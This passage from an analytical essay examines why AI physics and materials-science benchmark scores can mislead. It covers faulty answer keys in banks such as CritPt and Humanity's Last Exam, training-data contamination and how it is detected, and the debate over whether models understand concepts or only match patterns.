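The scores of newer models are also consistent with faulty marking. Sous (2026) points out in *Is Physics Dead?* that GPT-6 Astra does no better on the original CritPt than GPT-5.6 Sol. The leading score is still only 35.7%. If the marking rejects right answers to a large share of the challenges, strong models will all level off at about the same score, however much they improve.

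#### A second correction of the same bank

Anthropic had already corrected CritPt for its own use. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, experts rewrote 31 of the 71 problem statements after these were flagged as underspecified, ambiguous or misprinted. That is 44% of the bank, close to the 38% that the Yale reviewers found faulty. With tools, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts at each problem, a figure that Ansari and colleagues quote.

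Two teams with different experts, models and judges got scores just under 90%, so the Yale result is less likely to come from one team's mistakes. But both teams used tools and language-model judges, so the agreement isn't fully independent support. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a high score, its judge was another Claude model, and the corrected version is internal, so outsiders can't check it.

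### Checks that did not start from one model's failures

Three other checks included questions regardless of whether a particular model had failed them, so they are better guides to how common faults are. However, two of the three cover all of Humanity's Last Exam or its other subjects.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images, using its agent Crow and independent experts. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Papers disagree, so an answer that conflicts with one is not necessarily wrong, and the share of wrong answers may be below 30%. One clear case of a wrong answer is for the question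 about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, where the reference answer is oganesson. Laboratories have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and the element may be neither a gas nor noble.

The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam responded with their own review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. When the organizers counted every question to which even one expert objected, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. Much of the dispute was therefore about how many experts have to object before a question counts as faulty. Under either rule, a model with perfect knowledge would have a substantial share of its answers marked wrong.

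Zhai and colleagues, at the Chinese company Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several models made eight attempts at it, and in-house experts decided whether to approve it. They approved 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two teams of specialists independently proposed the smallest changes that would fix them, and a final reviewer chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 are still uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the knowledge to judge them. Zhai and colleagues published these with a note on the expertise required.

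Only 27% of the bank passed unchanged, but this figure overstates the problem. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If scores on the other questions stayed about the same, those faulty questions make up roughly a quarter of the bank, and the remaining revisions apparently made little difference to the scores.

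A gain of 7 to 10 points is far smaller than the 31 points on HLE-Physics. Physics may have more faulty questions than other subjects, and the two studies tested different models. But Zhai and colleagues also checked the questions that models got right, and they repaired faulty questions, whereas Ansari and colleagues dropped them. The smaller gain is another reason to think that the one-sided procedure used on HLE-Physics exaggerated the correction. Zhai and colleagues' procedure may not be perfectly neutral either, since a question was more likely to pass if models could reproduce its answer.

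#### Six questions from a materials exam

Materials science question banks have had less scrutiny. Bajan and Lambard, in *Exploring the Expertise of Large Language Models in Materials Science*, removed six of MaScQA's 650 questions before testing models on the rest. One was a duplicate, and two depended on an image missing from the bank. For the other three, the answer key contains "Marks to all", meaning that the exam's organizers gave every candidate the mark.

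Two of those three concern a piece of rubber held at a fixed stretch. The stress in it falls from 10 to 5 megapascals in 40 days, and the questions ask for the relaxation time and the stress after 60 days. In the usual model, stress decays as 10 × e^(−t/τ), so τ = 40/ln 2, or about 58 days, and the stress after 60 days is about 3.5 megapascals. The questions look answerable, but a grader would reject every response because no number matches "Marks to all". The third asks which of four parts does not belong to the channels that carry molten metal into a sand mold. Bajan and Lambard objected that all four belong to the casting process.

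One of the removals was probably unnecessary. The question asks how long carbon takes to diffuse 5 millimeters into steel, and refers to a missing table of the error function, a standard function in diffusion problems. A solver who knows the function can do without the table. The data require erf(z) = 0.6, so z is about 0.595, and the time is

t = x²/(4Dz²) = (0.005)² / (4 × 6 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.354) ≈ 294,000 seconds,

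or 82 hours. The key accepts anything from 77 to 83.

The six questions are less than 1% of the bank. The figure for CMT-Benchmark is 60%, but the two aren't comparable, because Bajan and Lambard list defects visible from reading the entry, while the Yale reviewers worked through the physics. Exam questions are still likely to have fewer faults, because thousands of candidates try each one, and those who lose a mark to a bad question have good reason to complain. Perhaps only a few people read a new research-level question before it goes into a bank.

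### What the makers have done since

CritPt's makers revised their questions for the bank's second version, which supplies the 40 hard problems in the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis adopted those problems in October 2026 and also replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions. Both changes came about six weeks after the Yale audit. It is unclear whether the audit prompted them, and work on the new versions may well have begun before the audit.

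PHYBench is harder to check because it has published solutions for only 100 of its 500 problems. Ansari and colleagues asked for the rest but did not receive them. CMT-Benchmark published its reference solutions, so reviewers could examine all 50 questions, but the team did not have access to its automatic grader.

The makers had good reasons for many of the choices that caused problems, such as keeping solutions out of training data and using programs that mark the same answer the same way every time. They also took care over the questions. Experts spent an average of 40 hours on each CritPt challenge, time that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes as review. But however long the review takes, a specialist who has used one spin convention for years may never notice that a question doesn't state it. An outsider who tries to solve the question from its text alone is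 more likely to notice the omission.

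## When the model has already met the question

Faulty answer keys and strict graders mostly make a strong model's score too low, but prior exposure to the questions makes it too high. AI researchers call this exposure "contamination", meaning that the training data included test questions, their answers or close rewordings.

### Degrees of exposure

Developers train language models on web text, books and collections of solved problems, so a test question may appear in a model's training data in several forms. The table gives examples for MatSciBench's spring-steel question, whose answer is 926 MPa.

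| Form of exposure | Example | What the model could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The printed question, followed by "926 MPa" | Repeat the number |
| Paraphrase or translation | The same data in other words, or in Hindi | Recognize the problem and repeat the number |
| Same problem with new numbers | A resilience of 3 MPa and a modulus of 200 GPa | Repeat the method and redo the arithmetic |
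| Published worked solution | A forum post that derives σ = √(2UE) and inserts the data | Repeat the method, the number or both |
| The textbook itself | A chapter that defines the modulus of resilience | Work out the answer |

Developers commonly search their training data for exact copies of test questions and remove them. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), this can leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions, and training examples that other models wrote. The model-written examples can contain answers that an older model memorized, even if the original wording of the question never appears in the new model's data.

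### Where learning ends

A physics test should reward knowing physics, and physicists learn much of it from books, so a model that has read a textbook hasn't cheated. A student who remembers that U = σ²/(2E) and applies it to an unfamiliar steel has done what the course asked, unlike one who writes "926" because they saw the exam paper beforehand. It is harder to judge a student who has practiced on 50 problems just like the one on the exam.

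Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count a training example as a duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question, even if the example poses a more general problem. That is reasonable for the programming exercises in which they searched for duplicates. In physics, though, it would make the textbook's derivation of σ = √(2UE) a duplicate of every question of this type, even though learning general results like that is the point of studying physics.

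It seems better to judge exposure by the conclusion someone wants to draw from the score. Exposure is a problem when it raises the score more than it raises performance on the other questions the conclusion covers. Practice on old papers from India's GATE exam is fair preparation if the conclusion is that a model can answer GATE questions. If the conclusion is that the model is good at metallurgy, the same practice may inflate the score, because the model may have learned the examiners' habits too. A memorized answer of "926" is contamination under either conclusion, because it doesn't help with questions about any other steel.

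Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for the intermediate case, in which training on copies of some questions in a bank improves a model's score on the bank's other questions but not on related banks.

Something similar may have happened to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that Yang trained on physics problems after removing near-duplicates of the test questions. Averaged over three training runs, the model gained 18.3 points on PhysOlym-A but lost 0.8 points on the open-ended part of PhysUniBench. The training problems came from a corpus that includes other problems from the same Olympiad handouts and Estonian competitions as PhysOlym-A, so the model may have become better at problems from those sources in particular. Yang instead argues that a model gains most on a bank where it still has room to improve, but the model started at about 35% on PhysUniBench, so it had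 plenty of room there too.

One objection is that this doesn't matter to users if developers train on every common type of problem, because most users' questions will then be of a familiar type and the model will answer them well, however shallow its learning is. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that covering the common types is a reasonable aim, but want developers to state it openly, because a score on familiar types of question is then no evidence about unfamiliar ones. Such a score may be enough for an engineer who needs routine calculations, but a researcher whose problem has no close precedent needs different evidence.

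### Why exams and textbooks are especially exposed

Exam organizers have to publish the answer key so that candidates can check their marks. Coaching companies and former candidates then have good reasons to post full solutions. MaScQA draws on such an exam, so a recent Qwen model's score of 94.8% may come partly from memory, though it's impossible to tell how much from the score alone.

Textbook problems circulate in a similar way, through solution manuals, lecture notes and homework forums. Zhang and colleagues chose MatSciBench's ten books partly because they contain solutions and are accessible online, which also makes them easy for developers to collect as training data. Leaving a book out of the training data doesn't guarantee that a model has never seen its problems, because the same exercise may appear in another book. Yang found an identical problem in two textbooks from the publisher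 OpenStax.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, nine from each of its 57 subjects. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the first five search results, together with the correct answer. They flagged 13.8% of all the questions, but four of the nine in conceptual physics, four of the nine in electrical engineering and three of the nine in college physics. With only nine questions per subject, four hits are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 73%. Finding a question on the web also doesn't show that a particular developer collected it.

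Some models are deliberately trained on questions similar to those in the test. Zheng and colleagues divided their PHYSICS dataset into a training part and a test part, both drawn from the same collection of books, and supplied solutions by strong models for the training part. Using the two parts this way is a legitimate method of studying the effect of training, but the resulting score is not comparable with that of a model that has not trained on this material.

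A question bank can also become training data. Yang's training corpus includes problems from UGPhysics and PhysReason, which other researchers use as tests.

### Finding copies in the training data

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for copies of test questions. Yang's method has three stages, and a simple problem shows why one isn't enough.

- A ball falls from a height of 20 m. How fast is it moving when it hits the ground?
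- A stone falls from a height of 20 m. Find its speed when it hits the ground.

These are the same problem, with the same answer of about 20 m/s. The first stage breaks each text into 5-grams, which are sequences of five consecutive words, such as "falls from a height of". If A and B are the two sets of 5-grams, their Jaccard overlap is the number they share divided by the number of different 5-grams in both sets together:

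J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The first version has 19 words and therefore 15 5-grams, and the second has 17 words and 13 5-grams. They share four 5-grams, three from the phrase about the height and one from "when it hits the ground". The overlap is 4/(15 + 13 − 4), or 0.17. Yang's check flags pairs at 0.4 or more, so it misses this one. Changing a single word can break five 5-grams, so a few changes are usually enough to hide a copy. If we change only the height in the first version, to 45 m, the overlap is 10/20, or 0.5, and the check flags the pair. It could miss a version with several new numbers.

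The second stage compares meaning instead of wording. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, 1,024 in this case, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If **a** and **b** are the lists for two problems, their cosine similarity is

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Yang flags pairs at 0.85 or more. A reworded problem from UGPhysics had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.31 with the original but a cosine similarity of 0.91, so the second stage caught what the first had missed.

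This stage also flags many pairs that only share a topic, such as two different problems about falling balls. In the third stage, a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) checks whether the problems in each flagged pair are near-duplicates, meaning that one is a paraphrase of the other or the same problem with new numbers.

#### What the audit found

Yang compared three public collections of training problems with six physics banks. The 5-gram check found no overlap. Embeddings then produced 4,846 candidate pairs for SciInstruct, a collection of about 42,000 physics and chemistry problems, and the language model confirmed 134 of these pairs as near-duplicates. The other two collections produced 75 candidate pairs in total, and the model confirmed none of them, although the audit covered only 200 problems from one of these collections.

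| Cosine similarity | Candidate pairs in SciInstruct | Confirmed near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 17 | 17 (100%) |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 127 | 10 (7.9%) |
| 0.87 to 0.90 | 1,159 | 54 (4.7%) |
| 0.85 to 0.87 | 3,543 | 53 (1.5%) |

The count of 134 could be too low or too high. About 40% of the confirmed pairs come from the lowest band, just above the threshold, so there are probably more below it that nobody examined. But if the language model wrongly confirmed only 1% of the pairs that merely share a topic, nearly 50 of the 134 would be errors. Yang made some manual spot checks but left a proper comparison with human judgments for later.

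Yang also compared 1,679 problems that had already passed through the usual 5-gram cleaning with an internal set of 500 test questions. The 5-gram check flagged 56 of the problems (3.3%), all exact copies. Adding embeddings raised the number to 148 (8.8%). The total would have been 79 (4.7%) at a cosine threshold of 0.90 and 455 (27.1%) at 0.80.

Yang describes the increase from 3.3% to 8.8% as paraphrased leakage, but reports no third stage for this sample, so the 92 extra problems are only candidates. It is hard to guess how many of them a closer reading would confirm. The language model confirmed fewer than 3% of the candidates in SciInstruct, but when Yang checked another set of 69 candidates by hand, all of them were real near-duplicates, including a problem about an anti-reflective coating with a slightly different glass. Only the 3.3% is firm, because the 8.8% depends on the threshold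 and on the unexamined candidates.

Developers' own filters seem to miss most reworded copies. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for duplicates of programming problems. They then applied several published filtering methods, including OpenAI's for GPT-4 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.5, to the confirmed duplicates. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them. The researchers also found that one of the training sets accidentally included exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a bank of logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers had reported results. The developers have since corrected the error.

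### Questioning the model instead

The developers of most leading models don't disclose their training data, so outsiders have to judge from a model's behavior whether it has seen a question before. The simplest test is to give the model the start of the question and see whether it supplies the rest. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a bank of school mathematics problems. One question contains the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age," and a model that is given only "Jerica is" and continues with "twice Louis' age" has very likely seen the question.

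Reddy and Karmakar used a multiple-choice version of this test. They hid one of the wrong options, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to restore the missing text. Five of their six models restored it word for word in 13% to 21% of cases. This suggests the models had seen the questions before, since there are many ways to write a wrong answer, but it doesn't prove it, because some wrong options are predictable. If a question about a doubled speed offers 1/4, 1/2 and 2 as factors, anyone could guess that the fourth is 4.

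The headline result, that 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorization, is much weaker. A question counts if the model restores at least half the words of the hidden option or fills in one missing word from the question, which a good reader can often do from context. The sixth model, DeepSeek-R1, never filled in a word correctly, while the others did so at least half the time, so the program may have failed to read its answers.

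*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a subtler test. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the beginning of a text, then predicts it again with excerpts from similar texts placed in front. The excerpts tend to help with an unfamiliar text by showing the usual style and vocabulary, but with a memorized text they tend to interfere with a prediction that was already right. The score is the share of changed predictions that got worse. In one patent from a model's training data, the excerpts improved two predictions and worsened 11, for a score of 85%. In a newer patent, they improved ten and worsened one, for a score of 9%.

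On 11 open models with known training data, the test scored a collection of texts from the training data higher than an unseen collection about 95% of the time. It did much worse on leading commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant would instead of continuing the text. For the DeepSeek and Kimi models, material they had almost certainly seen scored about the same as material from 2026. Lau and colleagues think this is because strong models predict ordinary text so well that the excerpts change few predictions. Finding no sign of contamination in a strong model is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't seen a bank. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that evaluations of methods that rely on the probabilities a model assigns to a text have also found weak signals in modern models, and that small changes in wording can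 change the result.

#### MatSciBench's clean result

Zhang and colleagues tested MatSciBench for leakage with an existing method that works only on models running on the tester's own computers. They used five small models, two from Qwen-2.5 and three from Gemma-3. Both of the method's measures were slightly above 1 for every model, between 1.04 and 1.28, and the team concluded that there was no evidence of leakage in these models.

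That conclusion is properly limited, but a reader could mistake it for a finding about the whole bank. The five small models tested scored between 12% and 45% on the questions without images. The leakage test did not include DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which scored around 75%. OpenAI does not release GPT-5's weights, so it could not be tested, and the available software was not suited to very large models such as DeepSeek-R1. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) also found that large models benefit more than small ones from the same exposure. The clean result is therefore very little evidence that the MatSciBench scores people are most likely to quote are free of leakage.

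### From overlap to an effect on the score

Even a perfect search for copies would leave open how much they changed the score. A model may meet a question once among trillions of words and retain nothing useful, or it may remember the answer to a question that it could have solved anyway. If a share d of a bank's questions had copies in the training data, and exposure raised the model's accuracy on those questions from a₀ to a₁, the score is too high by

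d × (a₁ − a₀).

An audit estimates only d, the share of questions with a near-duplicate in the training data. For example, Yang confirmed 46 near-duplicate pairs between SciInstruct and 1,000 four-option questions from PhyX, so at most 4.6% of those questions have a confirmed near-duplicate. If a model trained on SciInstruct would have solved 74% of the duplicated questions without seeing the copies, and exposure raised that to 100%, its overall score would rise by at most 0.046 × 0.26, or 1.2 percentage points. The real effect could be larger if practice on the copies also helps with other questions in the bank.

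The difference between a₁ and a₀ is hard to observe because nobody can run the same model with and without what it has memorized. Some developers instead compare a model's scores on questions that did and didn't appear in its training data. *HRM-Text* (2026) sorts test questions by how much of their text also occurs in the training data, in matching runs of 13 or 20 tokens. The larger of two models showed a significant difference on one bank with 13-token runs, but none with 20-token runs. Such comparisons can overstate the effect of exposure, because questions that appear all over the web may be standard ones that are easy anyway. They can also understate it, because the "clean" group may include questions the model was trained on in paraphrased form.

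Reddy and Karmakar report an "estimated performance gain" of 5.4 points for science and engineering subjects. They calculated it by multiplying an accuracy of 0.74, an exposure rate of 0.181 and a fixed factor of 0.4. They did not base it on a comparison between exposed and unexposed questions, so the effect is assumed rather than measured.

#### The 46-point gap

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 46 points lower on the open-ended PhysOlym-A than on the multiple-choice PhyX. Memorization could explain the drop, since Yang had screened PhysOlym-A for overlap with other collections, but so could the differences in format and difficulty.

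Difficulty alone can move a score by tens of points. The competition organizers rated the difficulty of the Estonian problems in PhysOlym-A from 1 to 10. Under strict marking, Claude solved 58.8% of the problems at the easiest level and none at four of the other levels.

The physics part of OlympiadBench is a fairer comparison because it also consists of open-ended competition problems. Claude scored 50.4% on it and 33.4% on PhysOlym-A, and Yang attributes most of that 17-point gap to the screening and novelty of PhysOlym-A. It is doubtful that this explanation applies to models in general, since GPT-4o scored almost the same on both banks (19.7% and 19.5%), while Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. Perhaps Qwen's training data included OlympiadBench problems and GPT-4o's did not. But the banks may also differ in their diagrams, topics and difficulty, which can affect some models more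 than others.

The problems in PhysOlym-A aren't new either. Yang calls 499 of the 500 "novel-source" because they are missing from the four other collections in that comparison. They come from public Olympiad archives and handouts, some more than 20 years old. Eight of the confirmed near-duplicate pairs in SciInstruct involve PhysOlym-A. Claude may have been trained on problems from both banks, so the 46 points can't measure memorization.

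#### Experiments that control exposure

To isolate the effect of having seen a question, researchers have to control what a model is trained on. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes training a small Qwen model on either 15,000 clean examples or 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire question banks, including the hardest part of GPQA. Average accuracy was 42.5% after clean training and 53.3% after contaminated training, so the contaminated model still got nearly half the questions wrong after seeing each one three times. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, reached 61.2%, so a much larger set of clean examples raised the average more than leaked answers did. *Gaperon* (2025) also describes deliberate training on test data and reports a limit to how far this could raise scores without damaging the model's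 general abilities.

Schaeffer and colleagues trained small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a bank of competition mathematics. Up to ten copies made little difference, but performance jumped at around 100. The effect weakened when the models received more fresh data, and also when the solutions were long, because a model reciting a long solution has more chances to make a mistake. This suggests that long derivations in physics are harder to recite than short answers. However, the largest model had only 344 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest current models, and could do almost no mathematics without the copies.

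Those small models lost their gains when the questions had new wording or new numbers. In *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026), larger models still showed gains on paraphrased tasks. Singh wrote 2,048 database and programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. One version of each model learned the facts for half the tasks, and a second version learned those for the other half. Comparing the two versions on the same task canceled out differences in difficulty. Without the fact, accuracy was about 25%, as expected from guessing. Learning the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, or 3.2 to 10.3 points when the tasks were paraphrased.

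Singh's design shows that exposure caused the gain, and that rewording a question doesn't always remove it. The size of the gain doesn't apply to physics, because a model can only recall or guess the answers in Singh's tasks. It can also calculate the answer to a physics question, so recall can add less.

Spiesberger and colleagues tried to expose models to reworded questions at a realistic rate. They estimated from Olmo's training data that about 4 in every 10,000 examples duplicate a given programming exercise. They then added duplicates at that rate for half of the 250 questions in MuSR, a bank of reasoning problems set in short stories, and trained three models with and without them. The exposed models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half, which had no duplicates, though part of Olmo's lead arose because its unexposed version got worse during training. The effect varied by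 bank. In a separate experiment, reworded logic puzzles from ZebraLogic barely helped, and reworded programming exercises also improved scores on a different programming bank, which looks more like real learning.

None of these experiments used a physics or materials bank. Researchers could run a similar test with MatSciBench by training two copies of an open model on the same general material, giving each the worked solutions to a different random half of the questions, and comparing the copies question by question. The gains of 3 to 11 points show that exposure can raise scores, but until someone runs this test, readers cannot correct a physics score by subtracting those gains.

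### Defenses and their costs

The easiest defense is a marker, a unique string of characters that a bank's makers put in their files so that developers can filter the files out. It works only if developers apply the filter, and it fails when somebody copies a question to another site without the string.

Another easy method, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* credits to Ishida and colleagues, is to write questions with several acceptable answers and put only one of them in the key. For example, a question could tell the solver to work out the yield strength and then add either 1 or 2. A solver who knows the physics but hasn't seen the key will match it half the time. On 100 such questions, a score of 65 or more would be good evidence of exposure, because it would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. However, even a perfect solver now averages 50%, and the bank needs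 more questions to separate strong models.

CritPt withholds its answers, which prevents a model from memorizing the official key, but the questions are public, and other people can solve them and post the results. TPBench keeps most of its questions private as well, which offers more protection. Even then, testers usually have to send the questions to a company's servers to test its model. An unpublished problem may also rest on a published result that the model has memorized, which is a difficulty for TheoPhysEval in particular.

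Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, as the outside review of CritPt showed. When a bank is fully private, outsiders can't check the questions for faults. A low score may then mean that the problems are hard or that they are flawed, and readers have to trust the makers about which it is.

With regular replacement, the makers keep each set of questions private while it is in use, then publish it with its solutions and the models' responses when a new set takes over. Outsiders can then check everything, but only after the scores have had their influence. Replacing all 71 of CritPt's research problems, at more than 40 hours each, would take over 2,800 hours of expert work. A new set may also be easier or harder than the last, which makes a model's progress hard to follow unless testers run old and new models on both sets.

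Makers could release a random half of the questions with their solutions and keep the other half private. Outsiders could check the published half, and because the split is random, the share of faulty questions they find would be a fair estimate for the private half too. Only the published questions could enter later models' training data, so a higher score on that half would be evidence of exposure. With 500 questions and scores of about 80%, the difference between the halves would have a standard error of 3.6 points, so the comparison could detect an effect of seven points or more. It would miss any shallow generalization, however, because practice on the published half would raise the scores on both.

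## What understanding would add to right answers

A question that isn't in a model's training data can still resemble thousands of questions that are. If the model answers it correctly, it may have reasoned from the physics or relied on the resemblance, and the answer alone doesn't show which. People usually call the first "understanding" and the second "pattern matching", but the terms are only worth arguing over if they predict different behavior.

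### Where the two explanations differ

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes understanding as having a mental model that is sensitive to the structure of its subject. Someone can get perfect exam scores without such a model. The paper suggests testing for understanding by asking the person to explain the principle, handle a counterfactual, or solve an especially challenging case.

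A solver who understands the physics works from the relations that determine the answer, while one who matches patterns reuses a solution because the question looks like earlier ones. Both can use U = σ²/(2E) to get 926 MPa for the spring steel, but they should behave differently in the situations below.

| Situation | Understanding | Pattern matching |
|---|---|---|
| The question describes a spring that has to absorb a blow, without mentioning the modulus of resilience | Sees that stored energy is the governing principle | Misses the formula because the usual words are absent |
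| The material is rubber, whose stress does not rise in proportion to strain | Rejects the formula | Uses it anyway |
| Stress rises with the square of the strain | Works out that the energy is a third of stress times strain | Gives the familiar half |
| The solver has just explained where the half comes from | Calculates in line with the explanation | May contradict it |

These are the ends of a range, because experts recognize problem types too. Suppose a 10-gram bullet moving at 300 m/s lodges in a hanging block of wood, and the two together weigh 2 kg. Momentum is conserved in the collision, so they start to swing at 1.5 m/s and rise 11 centimeters. The bullet's 450 joules would be enough to lift them 23 meters, but nearly all of that energy turns into heat in the wood. Few physicists work out afresh which principle to use. They see a bullet and a block and think of momentum, because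 they have met the problem many times.

But a physicist can also explain why starting with energy is wrong, and would notice if the bullet bounced off instead. Students seem to move along the range as they learn. According to *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (2026), Chi and colleagues found in 1989 that students who connected the steps of a solution to principles relied less on the worked examples when solving later problems. So it's more useful to ask which features of a question trigger a solution, and whether the solver notices when those features are misleading. A model could be near one end of the range in quantum mechanics and near the other in circuit theory.

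### Why a short exam works for students

An exam samples a tiny part of a subject, but teachers can draw broad conclusions from it, partly because students' mistakes are predictable. Physics teachers have built tests called concept inventories around these mistakes, with wrong options that express common preconceptions (*Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT*, 2023). These tests have often shown that few students fully understand force even after a traditional course. The Force Concept Inventory, on Newtonian mechanics, is one of the most widely used and has 33 shared translations, by far the most for any physics inventory (*Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI*, 2025).

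A ball thrown straight up illustrates how such tests work. If we ignore the air, the only force on the ball after it leaves the hand is gravity, which pulls it down the whole time. Many students think the force must point the way the ball moves, so they expect an upward force as it rises and none at the top. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) examines such questions from a similar inventory, in groups of three that follow an object as it reverses direction. Each group has a common pattern of wrong answers that matches the misconception.

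Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned this observation into a general argument. They call any way of sorting examples into valid and invalid uses of a concept an interpretation, f, and the correct one f\*. People hold only the interpretations in some limited set F. A keystone is a smallest set of questions, S, such that

if f is in F, and f agrees with f\* on every question in S, then f = f\*.

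If students either understand the thrown ball or have the usual misconception, one question about the rising ball is a keystone, because anyone who gets it right will also be right about the top and the way down. But suppose a model could produce any of the eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers to these three questions. Four of them include a right answer about the rising ball, and three of those four include a mistake on another question. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages, for cases where a solver passes a test that would prove understanding in a person but doesn't have the concept.

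Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do, but their definitions support a weaker claim. A model could have a misconception that no student has ever had, and the exam would still work if that misconception led to a wrong answer on one of its questions. The exam misleads only when its questions happen to miss the misconception. They also accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample, but they object to inferring from the exam that the model can do other things.

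### Models that explain a concept and then misuse it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins, cases where a model can define a concept but not use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misjudged whether an example was valid about 27.5% of the time, which the paper reports as 55% because it doubles the rate so that guessing would count as 100%. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that they did not.

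This is good evidence that a correct definition from those models was a poor guide to what they could do. It is weaker evidence that they failed in ways people don't, because no group of people did the same tasks, and the paper instead gives examples that people who understood the concept would supposedly get right. A physics teacher would not accept a definition as proof of understanding, since a student can recite Newton's second law and still draw an upward force on a rising ball. Mancoridis and colleagues tried requiring correct classifications as well as a definition, but this made passing only modestly more informative.

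The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and even then they differed greatly. When judging examples they had produced, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. In a separate test, models wrote, answered and graded questions related to ones they had solved. In that test, o3-mini's grades differed from the expected grades about a third of the time, though some of the answers it graded were deliberately "slightly incorrect", and slight errors are easy to miss.

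*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think. On one question bank, a Llama model identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but applied that knowledge correctly only 27.5% of the time. On a second bank the gaps were under nine points, and on a third, one model did better at applying than at identifying. The gap seems to depend heavily on the model and the task, so its size in physics has to be measured separately.

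### A concept inventory that no model had seen

In early tests on the Force Concept Inventory, models' wrong answers often mirrored students' misconceptions, which gave some support to the idea that models make human mistakes. But the inventory had been public for decades, so a model could have learned the misconceptions along with the questions. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using 21 questions about relative motion that had never appeared online. They asked three models each question 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students. GPT-5.2 ran without its reasoning mode, and turning that mode on raised its average to about 85%.

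The models mostly made different mistakes from the students. On six questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning chose the same wrong option at least 40% of the time, and that option was never the students' most common wrong answer. Tufino and colleagues also stress that each model's wrong answers cluster on one option while students' spread out. That comparison is less informative because it sets 30 attempts by one model against single attempts by 267 students, and one student who took the test 30 times would probably be consistent too.

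Most of the mistakes came from misreading the pictures. In one question, a drone flies straight across a river while Alice passes on a boat, and the solver must compare the drone's speed as seen by Alice with its speed as seen from a bridge. The two motions are at right angles, so Alice sees the higher speed, √(v² + w²), where v is the drone's speed seen from the bridge and w is the boat's speed. About 84% of the students got this right. In all 30 attempts, GPT-5.2 took the drone to be flying partly along the river and answered that nobody could tell without numbers, which would have been reasonable for a drone on that path.

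Another failure looks more like pattern matching. The English translation of one question used the word "comoving", which has a technical meaning in relativity that the Italian original lacks. GPT-5.2 chose the wrong answer 97% of the time. When the team replaced the word with "attached", the model was right 80% of the time. The translation was arguably at fault, but the Gemini models answered correctly with either word.

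These results support one of the points made by Mancoridis and colleagues, that a model's wrong answers on a concept inventory can't be used to diagnose its misconceptions as a student's can. The results don't show that the right answers hide misconceptions. All three models scored nearly perfectly on 11 of the 21 questions, which would be hard to explain if they had no usable grasp of relative motion.

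### The argument from breadth and novelty

A defender of the models can reply that they now solve too many different problems, and too many new ones, for pattern matching to be a plausible explanation. The models could not have copied the answers to the unpublished inventory. CritPt's problems came from physicists' own research, and the best models solve most of them once experts have corrected the bank. Ansari and colleagues point out that models have also helped to resolve longstanding conjectures in mathematics, for which there was no solution to copy.

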